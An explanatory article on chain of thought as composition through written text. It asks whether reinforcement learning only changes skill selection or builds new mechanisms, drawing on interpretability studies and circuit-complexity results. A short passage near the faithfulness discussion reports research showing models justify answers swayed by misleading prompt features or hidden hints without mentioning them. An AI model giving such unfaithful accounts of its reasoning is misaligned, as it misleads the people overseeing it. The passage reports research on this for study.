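# Chain of Thought as Composition Through Text: Does Reinforcement Learning Need to Build New Mechanisms in the Weights?

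## What does it mean to say that a model composes skills through the text it writes?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Many questions people ask these models require several skills in a row. To find g(f(x)), for example, a model has to work out f(x) and then apply g to the result. It can write f(x) as part of its answer, read it back along with the rest of the text, and then apply g to it. This is composition through text. The alternative is latent composition, in which the network combines the two skills internally without writing f(x).

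The distinction matters to a dispute about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a checker rewards correct answers. This training makes models much better at multi-step problems. On one view, the model already had the skills it needs and combines them through the text it writes, and training only changes which skill it uses next, without building new mechanisms.

### Tokens and forward passes

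Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. In one run of the network, called a forward pass, the model takes the text so far, processes it through a fixed number of layers, and outputs a probability for every token on the list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) has 32 layers and a list of 128,000 tokens. Each pass uses the same 32 layers however hard the question is.

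To generate text, the software running the model draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token, which Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, as

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

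Chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer and reads back as it continues. People first got models to do this by adding a line to the prompt telling them to think step by step, and models are now trained to do it routinely. A 32-layer model that writes a hundred tokens of chain of thought runs all its layers a hundred times before it starts the answer, and each run can use the tokens written by the earlier ones.

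### One problem, two routes

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills it already has. The researchers wrote 25 small functions on strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats, so func_16('aab') is 'ab', and func_15 wraps each character in « and », so func_15('ab') is '«a»«b»'. Because the names are meaningless and the questions leave out the definitions, a model has to get the rule from its weights to answer correctly.

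The result depends on the order of the two functions. func_15(func_16('aab')) removes the repeat and then wraps, which gives '«a»«b»'. func_16(func_15('aab')) wraps first, which puts brackets between the two a's, so func_16 has no adjacent repeat to remove and the result is '«a»«a»«b»'. A model that can apply each function perfectly on its own can still get this wrong by applying them in the wrong order or applying only one.

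Each function here is a primitive, meaning a skill the model can perform correctly when asked for it alone. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes skills as "reusable primitives required to solve a reasoning task". In its example, the primitive is inserting one item into a binary search tree, a data structure for sorted items, and building the tree means repeating that step. It is much harder to decide what counts as one primitive outside toy settings.

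On the written route, the model starts evaluating func_15(func_16('aab')) by writing that func_16('aab') is 'ab'. The string 'ab' is now part of the text, so the model only has to evaluate func_15('ab'), a one-function problem of the kind it can already solve.

On the latent route, the model answers immediately, without writing out the intermediate string 'ab'. Suppose each character is one token and the answer so far reads '«a»«'. The next forward pass has to produce 'b', not 'a'. Because there is no written 'ab' to copy from, that single pass has to both discount the repeated letter in 'aab' and find the current position in the wrapped string. This is a different task from either primitive, so knowing how to do func_16 and func_15 separately does not guarantee that the weights contain a way to do it.

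There are cases in between. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) sort written reasoning by how much it leaves out, using a chain of four operations, f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(s₀)))). In explicit chain of thought, the model writes every operation and every value: s₁ = f₁(s₀), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on. In composed chain of thought, it writes s₂ = f₂(f₁(s₀)), which names both operations but skips the value between them. In implicit chain of thought, it might write only s₄ = f₄(s₃), leaving out the earlier operations and their values. In the string example, a model that writes "func_15(func_16('aab')) is '«a»«b»'" names both functions but still composes them latently, since 'ab' never appears. So the kind of composition depends on whether the intermediate value is in the text before the model needs it, not just on whether there is a chain of thought.

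Real traces are also messier than the scheme. Yuan and colleagues show one from a model after reinforcement learning, on a problem that applies three functions to the input 'htoek'. The functions remove vowels, double every character, and alternate lower and upper case. The model wrote the useful steps 'htk', 'hhttkk', and 'hHtTkK', the last of which is the correct answer. But it also doubled the letters of the original 'htoek', continued from there to 'hHtToOeEkK', went back, and then wrote out the correct steps more than once.

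### What training does to the probabilities

Pretraining first teaches the network to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a chosen set of questions with good answers. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a variant in which the good answers come from the model itself. Developers sample many answers, discard those that a checker finds wrong, and train on the rest.

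Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RL for short from now on, also starts from the model's own sampled answers, but it learns from the wrong ones as well. A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question GRPO samples a group of answers, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the comparison, called the advantage, as

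$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i and G is the size of the group. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how good an answer was, and here the group average does that job. Take eight answers of which two are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

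If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. Lambert notes that the same happens when all are right, so developers often pick problems the model solves some of the time. It therefore matters what a model could do before RL. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample succeeds with probability p and the samples are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Almost any model would reach 100% with unlimited samples, as Yuan and colleagues point out, so pass@k is meaningful only with a limit on k. Their limit is about a thousand. Here, a problem is within a model's support if the model before RL produces a complete correct solution often enough for one to turn up within such a limit.

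### The claim

The view described at the start has three parts. First, every written step uses a primitive that is already in the weights, so the model needs no new in-weight mechanism (a computation stored in its parameters) to combine primitives. Second, the written tokens carry the result of one step to the next. Third, RL changes only which primitive the model picks at each point, not its ability to carry out the primitive. The third part is the contentious one, and we call it the selection-only claim.

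If this claim is true, RL raises scores by making better use of skills the base model already had, and the reliability of those skills limits how far RL can go. If it is false, RL can add abilities that pretraining did not supply. The answer also matters for a growing amount of spending. Lambert puts the RL run for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 at 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and expects spending on the later stages of training to keep rising.

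Some notation makes the claim easier to test. It is home-made rather than standard:

$$P(\text{choice}, \text{result} \mid \text{text so far}) = \text{selection}(\text{choice} \mid \text{text so far}) \times \text{execution}(\text{result} \mid \text{choice}, \text{text so far})$$

The choice is a primitive and its input, such as func_16 on 'aab'. The result is what the model then writes, such as 'ab'. Selection is the probability that the model makes that choice given all the text so far, and execution is the probability that it writes that result once it has made the choice.

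The equation is the product rule of probability. It holds for every model, before and after any training, so it cannot be evidence for anything. The selection-only claim is that RL changes the first factor and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that a base model makes the right choice 30% of the time and carries out a chosen primitive correctly 90% of the time, with no second attempts. It then completes a single step with probability 0.27 and a two-step problem with probability 0.27², or about 7%. If RL raises selection to 95% and leaves execution unchanged, the model solves two-step problems about 73% of the time. On six-step problems, the base model succeeds in about one sample in 2,600 and the trained model in 39%. Someone who saw only those two figures might well conclude that RL had created the ability from nothing, although execution has not changed. Even with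 perfect selection, a model with 90% execution would solve six-step problems only 53% of the time, unless it learned to check its work and try again.

Measuring the two factors is straightforward when the model writes out its choices ("now apply func_16 to 'aab'"), because the token probabilities then show both. Often it doesn't, and someone has to decide which tokens reflect a choice. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a precedent, identifying "planning tokens" by their role in steering a solution. Selecting tokens by the model's uncertainty instead would mostly pick up other tokens. Although most planning tokens occur where the model's probability is spread over many possible next tokens, fewer than 10% of the high-uncertainty tokens in that analysis were planning tokens.

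### How strong is the claim?

People who argue that RL only teaches a model to use what it already has may mean different things, and evidence for one version of the claim is not evidence for another.

The weak form says that for any combination of primitives the model has, some sequence of choices would lead the existing weights to the right answer, so no new mechanism is needed in principle. This assumes more than the definition of a primitive, which requires only that the model succeeds when asked for the skill alone in a clean prompt. The weak form also requires the model to perform the skill correctly partway through a long trace, on an input it wrote itself, perhaps a few lines after an abandoned detour like 'hHtToOeEkK'.

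The middle form is that RL training, in practice, mostly changes selection. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) give the clearest statement of the view behind it in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They separate reasoning mechanisms, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking, from the heuristics that determine when to use each, and argue that RL primarily teaches the heuristics. Their mechanisms are broad types of reasoning move, much coarser than func_16, so their "what" and "when" match execution and selection only roughly. Still, their approach suggests a way to define "mostly", by combining the trained model's selection with the base model's execution and measuring how much of the improvement remains. Lambert describes a related idea, that everything after pretraining just draws out what the base model already contains. He expects it to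 hold for lighter training recipes but not for the compute-heavy ones behind frontier models.

The strong form of the claim is that RL changes only selection. GRPO gives some reason to doubt this, because it assigns one advantage to a whole answer. When a correct answer gets its +1.73, that number applies to the tokens that spell out 'ab' as well as to the words that picked func_16, so the update can change execution too. On the other hand, a token that already has a probability close to 1 has almost no room to rise, so the update barely changes it. If the primitives are close to perfect before RL starts, most of the change should still be in selection, which would support the middle form but not the strong one.

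*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, a controlled study from 2026, directly contradicts the strong form. It concludes that "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures", and it counts grouping small steps into stable larger ones as part of what RL does. Whether such a procedure is a new mechanism or only a well-learned habit of choosing depends partly on what counts as a primitive, because choosing is also a computation in the weights.

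## What happens, step by step, when a model composes through text?

Take func_15(func_16('aab')) again, where func_16 removes adjacent repeats and func_15 wraps each character in « and ». Suppose the model has just written that func_16('aab') is 'ab'. It still has several things to do before '«a»«b»' appears, and its weights have to supply all of them. One cycle looks like this:

1. Read the task and the text so far. The weights must turn a row of tokens into something that records which function sits inside which.
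2. Find which part is done. The model has to match the line about func_16 to the inner call in the question, or it will do that part again.
3. Choose the next primitive. Here that is func_15, so the weights need some version of the rule that the innermost unfinished function comes first.
4. Fetch its input. The right string is 'ab', but 'aab' is also in the text and looks much like it.
5. Execute the primitive. The weights must hold the rule for func_15.
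6. Write the result. '«a»«b»' takes several tokens and therefore several forward passes, and each pass has to work out how much of the string is already there.
7. Decide whether to stop. A model that gets this wrong might wrap the string a second time.

In the previous section's notation, applying func_15 and writing out its result are execution. The rest is selection, because a choice in that notation includes both the function and its input. Testing func_15 and func_16 separately checks hardly any of the selection, so the claim that RL needs no new mechanism assumes that earlier training has already built both the individual skills and a working cycle.

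### Iteration heads

In very small networks, researchers can see how the weights implement such a cycle. Nearly all language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feedforward block then processes the information at that position.

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on tasks that repeat a single update, sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). One of these tasks is parity, where the model reads a row of 0s and 1s and writes, for each digit, whether the number of 1s up to that point is even (0) or odd (1). For the input 1 0 1 1, the correct chain is 1 1 0 1.

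Suppose the model has written the first two states and needs the third. The four inputs occupy positions 1 to 4, a marker for the end of the input is at position 5, and the last written state is at position 7. The first attention head finds the end marker. The first feedforward block uses the two positions to compute the position of the next input, 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second head fetches that input, a 1. The second feedforward block combines it with the last written state, also a 1, and outputs 0. The researchers call this arrangement of weights an iteration head. They worked it out on paper, then found it in the trained networks' attention patterns. Blocking either head from attending to the position it needs reduced accuracy to near random.

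The part that finds and fetches doesn't depend on F, so it should work for other tasks too. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by taking a network trained only to copy its input and retraining only its second feedforward block on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. This is good evidence that selection and execution can be in separate parts of a network. But the retraining changed execution and left selection alone, the reverse of what RL does under the selection-only claim.

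The task is also easier than func_15(func_16('aab')) because it has only one function, so the network never has to choose between skills. A single-layer network also learned to write correct parity chains, so iteration heads are not the only solution.

### Two facts in a row

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, studied a task in which the operation changes from step to step. Their eight-layer model learned single facts about 2,000 made-up entities and 200 relations, then answered questions that chain two facts. A real-world equivalent is the input "United States, capital, river", which requires the model to go from the United States to Washington, D.C., and then to the Potomac. The middle entity, here Washington, D.C., is called the bridge.

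The researchers held back 5% of the single facts from the two-fact training questions, so the model learned these facts only one at a time. When it trained on final answers alone, it never learned to combine them, even after millions of training steps. When the training examples also wrote out the bridge, the model reached near-perfect accuracy on new questions about the other facts within about 4,000 steps, and it improved substantially on questions that combined the held-back facts.

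To see how, Yao and colleagues translated the network's internal states at each layer into the tokens they would produce, and swapped in states from other inputs to find which ones mattered. In the first forward pass, the bridge becomes readable at layer 3 for familiar combinations and layer 5 for unfamiliar ones, and the remaining layers carry it to the output. Once the bridge is in the text, the next pass uses the bridge and the second relation, and no longer uses the original entity or the first relation. In the string example, this would correspond to the model working from 'ab' and ignoring 'aab'. The next pass also has all eight layers available for the second fact. In the model trained without a written bridge, the bridge only becomes readable at layer 5, which leaves only the later layers for the second fact.

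This is a very clear example of composition through text. But supervised training built the circuit, using examples that always applied the first relation first. The researchers leave reinforcement learning for future work and note that the simple skills are much harder to identify in real tasks.

### Pretrained models

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2024) looked for the same behaviour in nine pretrained models with between 3 and 34 billion parameters. A typical problem gives A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 and asks for the value of A. The prompt also includes three worked examples. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a variable's value from the network's internal state at a given position and layer.

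Before a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters began its chain of thought on this problem, the best probe could read A correctly only 18% of the time, B 23%, and C 51%. During the chain all three reached 100%, and each first became reliably readable in the equation that states its value. The researchers could change the final answer by altering internal states where the model writes its steps, but not where it reads the problem. So on these problems the models seem to calculate as they write.

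Locating the cycle in particular heads is harder in pretrained models. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, found nothing as clear-cut as an iteration head in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran the model on simple word problems with and without chain of thought, then copied attention-head outputs from the chain-of-thought runs into the other runs, just before the model gave its answer. Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Copying a selected set together moved the model towards its chain-of-thought behaviour, while inserting random values did not. Some of that effect could come from the copied states already containing the answer. Copying from a different problem still worked, but less well, which suggests that the heads carry both general and problem-specific information.

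### Tracing a circuit through sampled text

These studies look at one position at a time or at short, fixed chains. The standard tools for finding circuits rely on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if some component's value changed slightly. Gradients don't work across a sampling step, because a small change in the probabilities either leaves the chosen token unchanged or replaces it with a different one.

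One way around the problem is to treat the text as fixed. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each written step, tracing the output back to the internal features and input tokens that contributed most to it. *GraphGhost* (2025) traces the answer back to the earlier tokens that led to it, repeats this for each of those tokens that the model wrote, and merges the resulting graphs. Both methods show how one particular text came about, but not what the model would have written if a component had behaved differently.

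A proposed method would cover that too, by borrowing policy gradients, the mathematics behind GRPO and most other RL algorithms for language models. Give each component j a dial zⱼ between 0 and 1. At 1 the component behaves normally, and at 0 it takes the value it would have had on a corrupted version of the input. Let H_z be the network with its dials at z, and let D be a score for a finished text, such as 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The effect of the dials on the average score L(z) is then

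$$\nabla_z L(z) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T} \sim H_z}\left[ D(x_{1:T}) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z \log H_z(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \right].$$

In practice, the method samples many chains of thought, computes how each dial would have changed the probability of each chain, and multiplies the result by that chain's score. It repeats this at several settings between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. RL uses the same formula, with the model's weights in place of dials and reward in place of D.

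The method would trace an error to the head that caused it, even if that head fetched the wrong string ten lines before the answer. Running it before and after RL could show which parts of the cycle had changed. However, nobody has implemented the proposal yet, and its estimates may be too noisy to use on long chains, where one different token early on can change everything after it. A compute-heavy fallback is to switch a component off, sample many new answers, and count the outcomes.

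### When the model picks the wrong skill

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can combine skills they have only just seen in the prompt. They gave 12 open models nine tasks, each combining two simple operations on words. In one, the symbol * means replacing each word with its opposite, and # means swapping the two words, so "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". The models already know opposites, but they have to learn from the examples what each symbol means.

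Extra examples of the simple operations made the models worse at combining them. When the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30, Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5%. The models often did only one of the two operations, and more examples of that operation made them more likely to do so.

Writing out the intermediate step didn't reliably fix the problem. Given "* Grow Respect #", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #". It then just had to swap the words, but it also took their opposites again and wrote "Respect Grow". It performed both operations correctly, so its only mistake was in choosing which to apply.

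Liu and colleagues then labelled each example to show which step it illustrates, with question marks for the missing steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the 12 models, with 30 examples of each simple operation and two of the combination.

| Model | No written step | Written step | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
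| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled 70B | 71.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |

The plain written step lowered accuracy in five of the 12 models, and accuracy was higher with labels than with the plain step in 11. Since the labels contain no information about opposites or swapping, they probably help mostly by improving selection. That fits the view that selection is often the bottleneck and can improve without any change to the weights. The evidence is weaker for current models, because the study includes no frontier system and the largest gains from a plain written step came in Llama 3.3 70B and the larger DeepSeek model, both newer than most of the others. Some errors may also come from the models not having properly learned the symbols, which were new to them.

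### How errors add up

A single wrong choice can ruin a long answer. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. A ten-step solution succeeds 35% of the time at 90% accuracy per step and 60% of the time at 95%. Even at 99%, a hundred-step solution succeeds only 37% of the time.

Errors are often not independent, which changes how many problems a model solves. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its problems and 80% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 90%, but it solves about 55% of ten-step problems, not the 35% expected if every step had an independent 10% chance of error.

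The formula also fails when the model can notice and repair its mistakes. Say that a check repairs a wrong step with probability c and spoils a correct one with probability d. The accuracy per step is then

$$p' = p(1-d) + (1-p)c.$$

With p = 0.9, c = 0.5 and d = 0, this gives a per-step success rate of 0.95, and success over ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. But if the check also spoils 5% of correct steps, success over ten steps is only 37%, barely better than without checking. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit.

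A written check also has to affect what comes next. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered numbers in a model's earlier steps and left a correct check after them. The model followed the check and recovered the right answer in one example, but ignored it and gave the wrong answer in another. The later section on what RL changes inside the network covers cases where backtracking doesn't affect accuracy.

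### Do the written steps carry the computation?

The ignored check raises a wider problem for the claim, which is that text can look like a calculation without the model using it as one. The model may already have the answer, or it may benefit from the extra forward passes regardless of which tokens it writes. There is some evidence for the second possibility. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), cited in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026), found that meaningless filler words could replace written steps on some synthetic tasks. So an improvement from writing more text does not by itself show that the model is composing through it.

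Wang and Wei edited finished chains of thought and asked a model to answer multiple-choice questions using the edited text. On 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% with no chain of thought and 84.2% with the full one. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only slightly, to 83.5%. Accuracy fell to 69.6% when all the words were shuffled individually, but only to 78.3% when they were shuffled in groups of three. Removing the sentences that stated the answer barely reduced accuracy. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. Wang and Wei conclude that most of the benefit comes from the words and their close neighbours, and very little from the order of the argument.

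That is weaker evidence against composition through text than it sounds, because the experiment only covers reading a finished chain. Once 'ab' and '«a»«b»' are both written, their order hardly matters, and someone could even delete 'ab' without changing the answer. But the model may still have needed 'ab' to write '«a»«b»'. The word-shuffling result is harder to explain this way. It suggests that, at least on multiple-choice questions, loose cues are often enough to pick the right option.

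In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked how a reasoning model's answer forms by cutting its text after each sentence, making it answer immediately, and recording its confidence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept only texts where the reasoning helped. Confidence usually jumped to its final level in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the text in the Gemma model and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

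Composition through text roughly predicts a sudden jump, because the model can't reach the answer until the last value it depends on is available. The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they cut the text at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole text and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is a little uneven because the second condition leaves a complete, correct solution in place, but it still shows that the earlier numbers matter a good deal.

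After the boundary, the models often kept questioning and rechecking their answer with little or no effect on it. In the error formula, c is close to zero for these late checks. But before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often settled on one answer with high confidence and later replaced it, so some revision is real.

Zhao and colleagues give a score to every step. They alter the numbers in a step and measure the change in the probability of the model's original answer, Δ. They do this once with the preceding steps intact, to see whether the step is necessary, and once with the preceding steps altered too, to see whether it is enough on its own. The score is the average size of the two effects:

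$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

They call steps with very low scores decorative. On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, which are supposed to carry results forward.

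These percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless, because the model has to answer immediately after the step being scored. In a chain of six functions, the first result may hardly affect an immediate answer, since five functions remain, but the model would still need it to write the second result. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps score higher on average, as this explanation predicts. They also found that Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy after they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, and lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. But that test also uses finished text, so later steps may still contain values that the deleted steps helped to produce.

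A better test for the claim would measure how much each step depends on the ones before it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this by estimating how the probability of each step changes when earlier steps are missing. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, the first and last steps had special influence, and the models may also have returned to the question midway or late in their reasoning. These patterns are only suggestive, because the method removes one step at a time and assumes that effects add linearly. It could easily miss a step's dependence on a value that the model wrote twice.

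Much of the argument about whether chain of thought is faithful is about whether the text mentions everything that influenced the answer, and often it doesn't. Dura and colleagues describe 2023 work by Turpin and others in which misleading features of the prompt influenced models' answers, and the models justified those answers without mentioning the features. The claim about composition can still hold in such cases, because it only requires the text to contain the values that later steps use. Dura and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Zaman and Srivastava, which found that a hint the model never mentions can still affect the answer through the chain of thought. Such a hint could change which step the model takes next, and so be part of selection, even if no one could find it by reading the text.

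## What do theorems about the expressive power of chain of thought imply for the claim?

Suppose five cups stand in a row, labelled A to E, and a list of instructions rearranges them. The first swaps the first two cups, the second moves the last cup to the front, and the third swaps the first two again. A model that composes through text can write the arrangement after each instruction, giving BACDE, EBACD and then BEACD. Each step needs only the last arrangement and the next instruction. Five cups have 120 arrangements, and there are 120 ways to rearrange them, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every step, however long the list is.

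This is close to a best case for the claim that RL needs no new mechanism, because a longer problem needs more steps but no new skills. Theorems about expressivity extend the idea to a huge range of problems. Expressivity is what a network of a given form can compute for some setting of its weights. Importantly, it doesn't depend on whether training would find that setting.

### Circuits and complexity classes

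The theorems compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal can pass through between an input and the output. Gates at the same depth can operate at the same time, so depth measures how many operations must happen in sequence. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Their size must grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

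A forward pass is much like such a circuit, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. It runs a fixed number of layers one after another, but each layer handles all positions in the text in parallel. The survey and the papers it covers use a few standard classes of problems.

| Class | What it allows | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
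| AC⁰ | Circuits of constant depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Does a row of bits contain a 0? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible | Is the number of 1s even or odd? |
| NC¹ | Circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows like log n | What do n rearrangements of five cups add up to? |
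| L | A computer whose working memory grows like log n, enough for a few pointers into the input | Where does a chain of references from item to item end? |
| P | A computer whose running time grows polynomially with n | What follows from a set of if-then rules? |

Each class contains the ones above it. TC⁰ is provably larger than AC⁰, but nobody has proved that any later class, even P, is larger than TC⁰. Most of the results below therefore assume, as nearly all complexity theorists do, that the classes differ.

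The cups show why that is plausible. If every instruction only moved some number of cups from the back to the front, a TC⁰ circuit could add up the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by five, because TC⁰ circuits can count. When the list also includes swaps, the order matters. Swapping the first two cups and then moving the last one to the front gives EBACD, while doing the same steps in the opposite order gives AEBCD. A circuit can still combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, and nobody knows how to keep it constant with circuits of reasonable size.

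*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses Barrington's 1986 proof that composing permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete. This means that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a problem about rearranging five cups. If a network of fixed depth could follow every list of instructions for rearranging the cups in one pass, TC⁰ would equal NC¹.

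### How the number of tokens changes what a transformer can do

A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes no intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its weights. The proof assumes that each internal number has about log n bits, where n is the input length, which is enough to record a position in the text. Real models use 16 or 32 bits regardless of length. Li and colleagues showed that with a fixed number of bits the limit drops to AC⁰, so a single pass can't determine whether a long input contains an odd or even number of 1s.

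Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that very short chains add little, since a network that writes on the order of log n tokens before answering stays within L. Li and colleagues tightened this bound to TC⁰ under slightly different assumptions. To see why, suppose every token is a single bit and the input has 1,024 tokens. A chain of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits has only 1,024 possible values, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the network would have written.

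If the number of tokens grows in proportion to n, a transformer can recognise every regular language. These are the problems that can be solved by a finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The cup problem is an example with 120 states. With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

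These results come from a more general one:

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. One token per machine step is always enough. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer, and the running time grows roughly with the square of the length because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

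The second half holds for ordinary transformers, but the first half assumes an idealised one. Each attention head must split its attention equally among the positions with the highest score and ignore the rest, a position can't attend to itself, and the network can normalise a chosen part of its internal state, where standard designs normalise all of it. Merrill and Sabharwal regard these as small departures from real models, and later work has relaxed some of the conditions. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as necessary. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that far fewer bits are enough if the machine has a known time limit, because the precision of the attention weights then only has to grow like the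 logarithm of the logarithm of that limit.

### One token per step of the machine

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the result about regular languages by designing the weights. In the cup example, the input is a start marker followed by n instructions, σ₁ to σₙ. The network writes the starting arrangement, q₀, and then one arrangement per token:

$$q_k = \delta(q_{k-1}, \sigma_k)$$

Here δ is the table with 14,400 entries. When the network has just written qₖ₋₁, that arrangement is already at the current position, so the next pass only has to fetch σₖ and look up the answer in δ.

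To find the right instruction, the network counts. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the start marker and the tokens written so far, with a value of 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. At the k-th written token this gives 1/k. The same method gives 1/j at the j-th instruction. The network then turns each fraction x into a vector,

$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2}}$$

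The dot product of two of these vectors is 1 if the fractions are equal and smaller otherwise, so a second head can pick out the instruction with j = k. A feedforward block looks up δ.

Every pass uses the same weights, no matter how many instructions came before it. The design closely resembles the iteration heads from the previous section, which Cabannes and colleagues found in trained networks, so training can produce something close to it.

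A Turing machine also has a tape that it can write on. In that version of the proof, each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the network adds up the earlier moves to get the current location, finds the most recent token written at that location, and copies the symbol recorded in that token. The text serves as the memory, and the number of layers stays fixed.

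Li and colleagues use a different construction, in which every token is the output of one gate. With T tokens, a transformer can simulate a circuit of T gates, using a fixed number of bits per number and an internal width that grows like log n. The position embeddings, the vectors that mark where each token is, store the circuit's wiring diagram. Each vector specifies the type of the next gate and where to find its two inputs.

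This difference matters for the claim about RL. Merrill and Sabharwal's network applies one rule to inputs of any length, so a longer problem needs no new weights. Li and colleagues' network also composes through text, but its weights store the whole solution in advance, with a separate entry for every token it writes and a different set of entries for every input length.

### How many tokens does a problem need?

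Proving that a problem can't be solved with fewer tokens is harder, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few such lower bounds exist. Some of the clearest ones concern composition.

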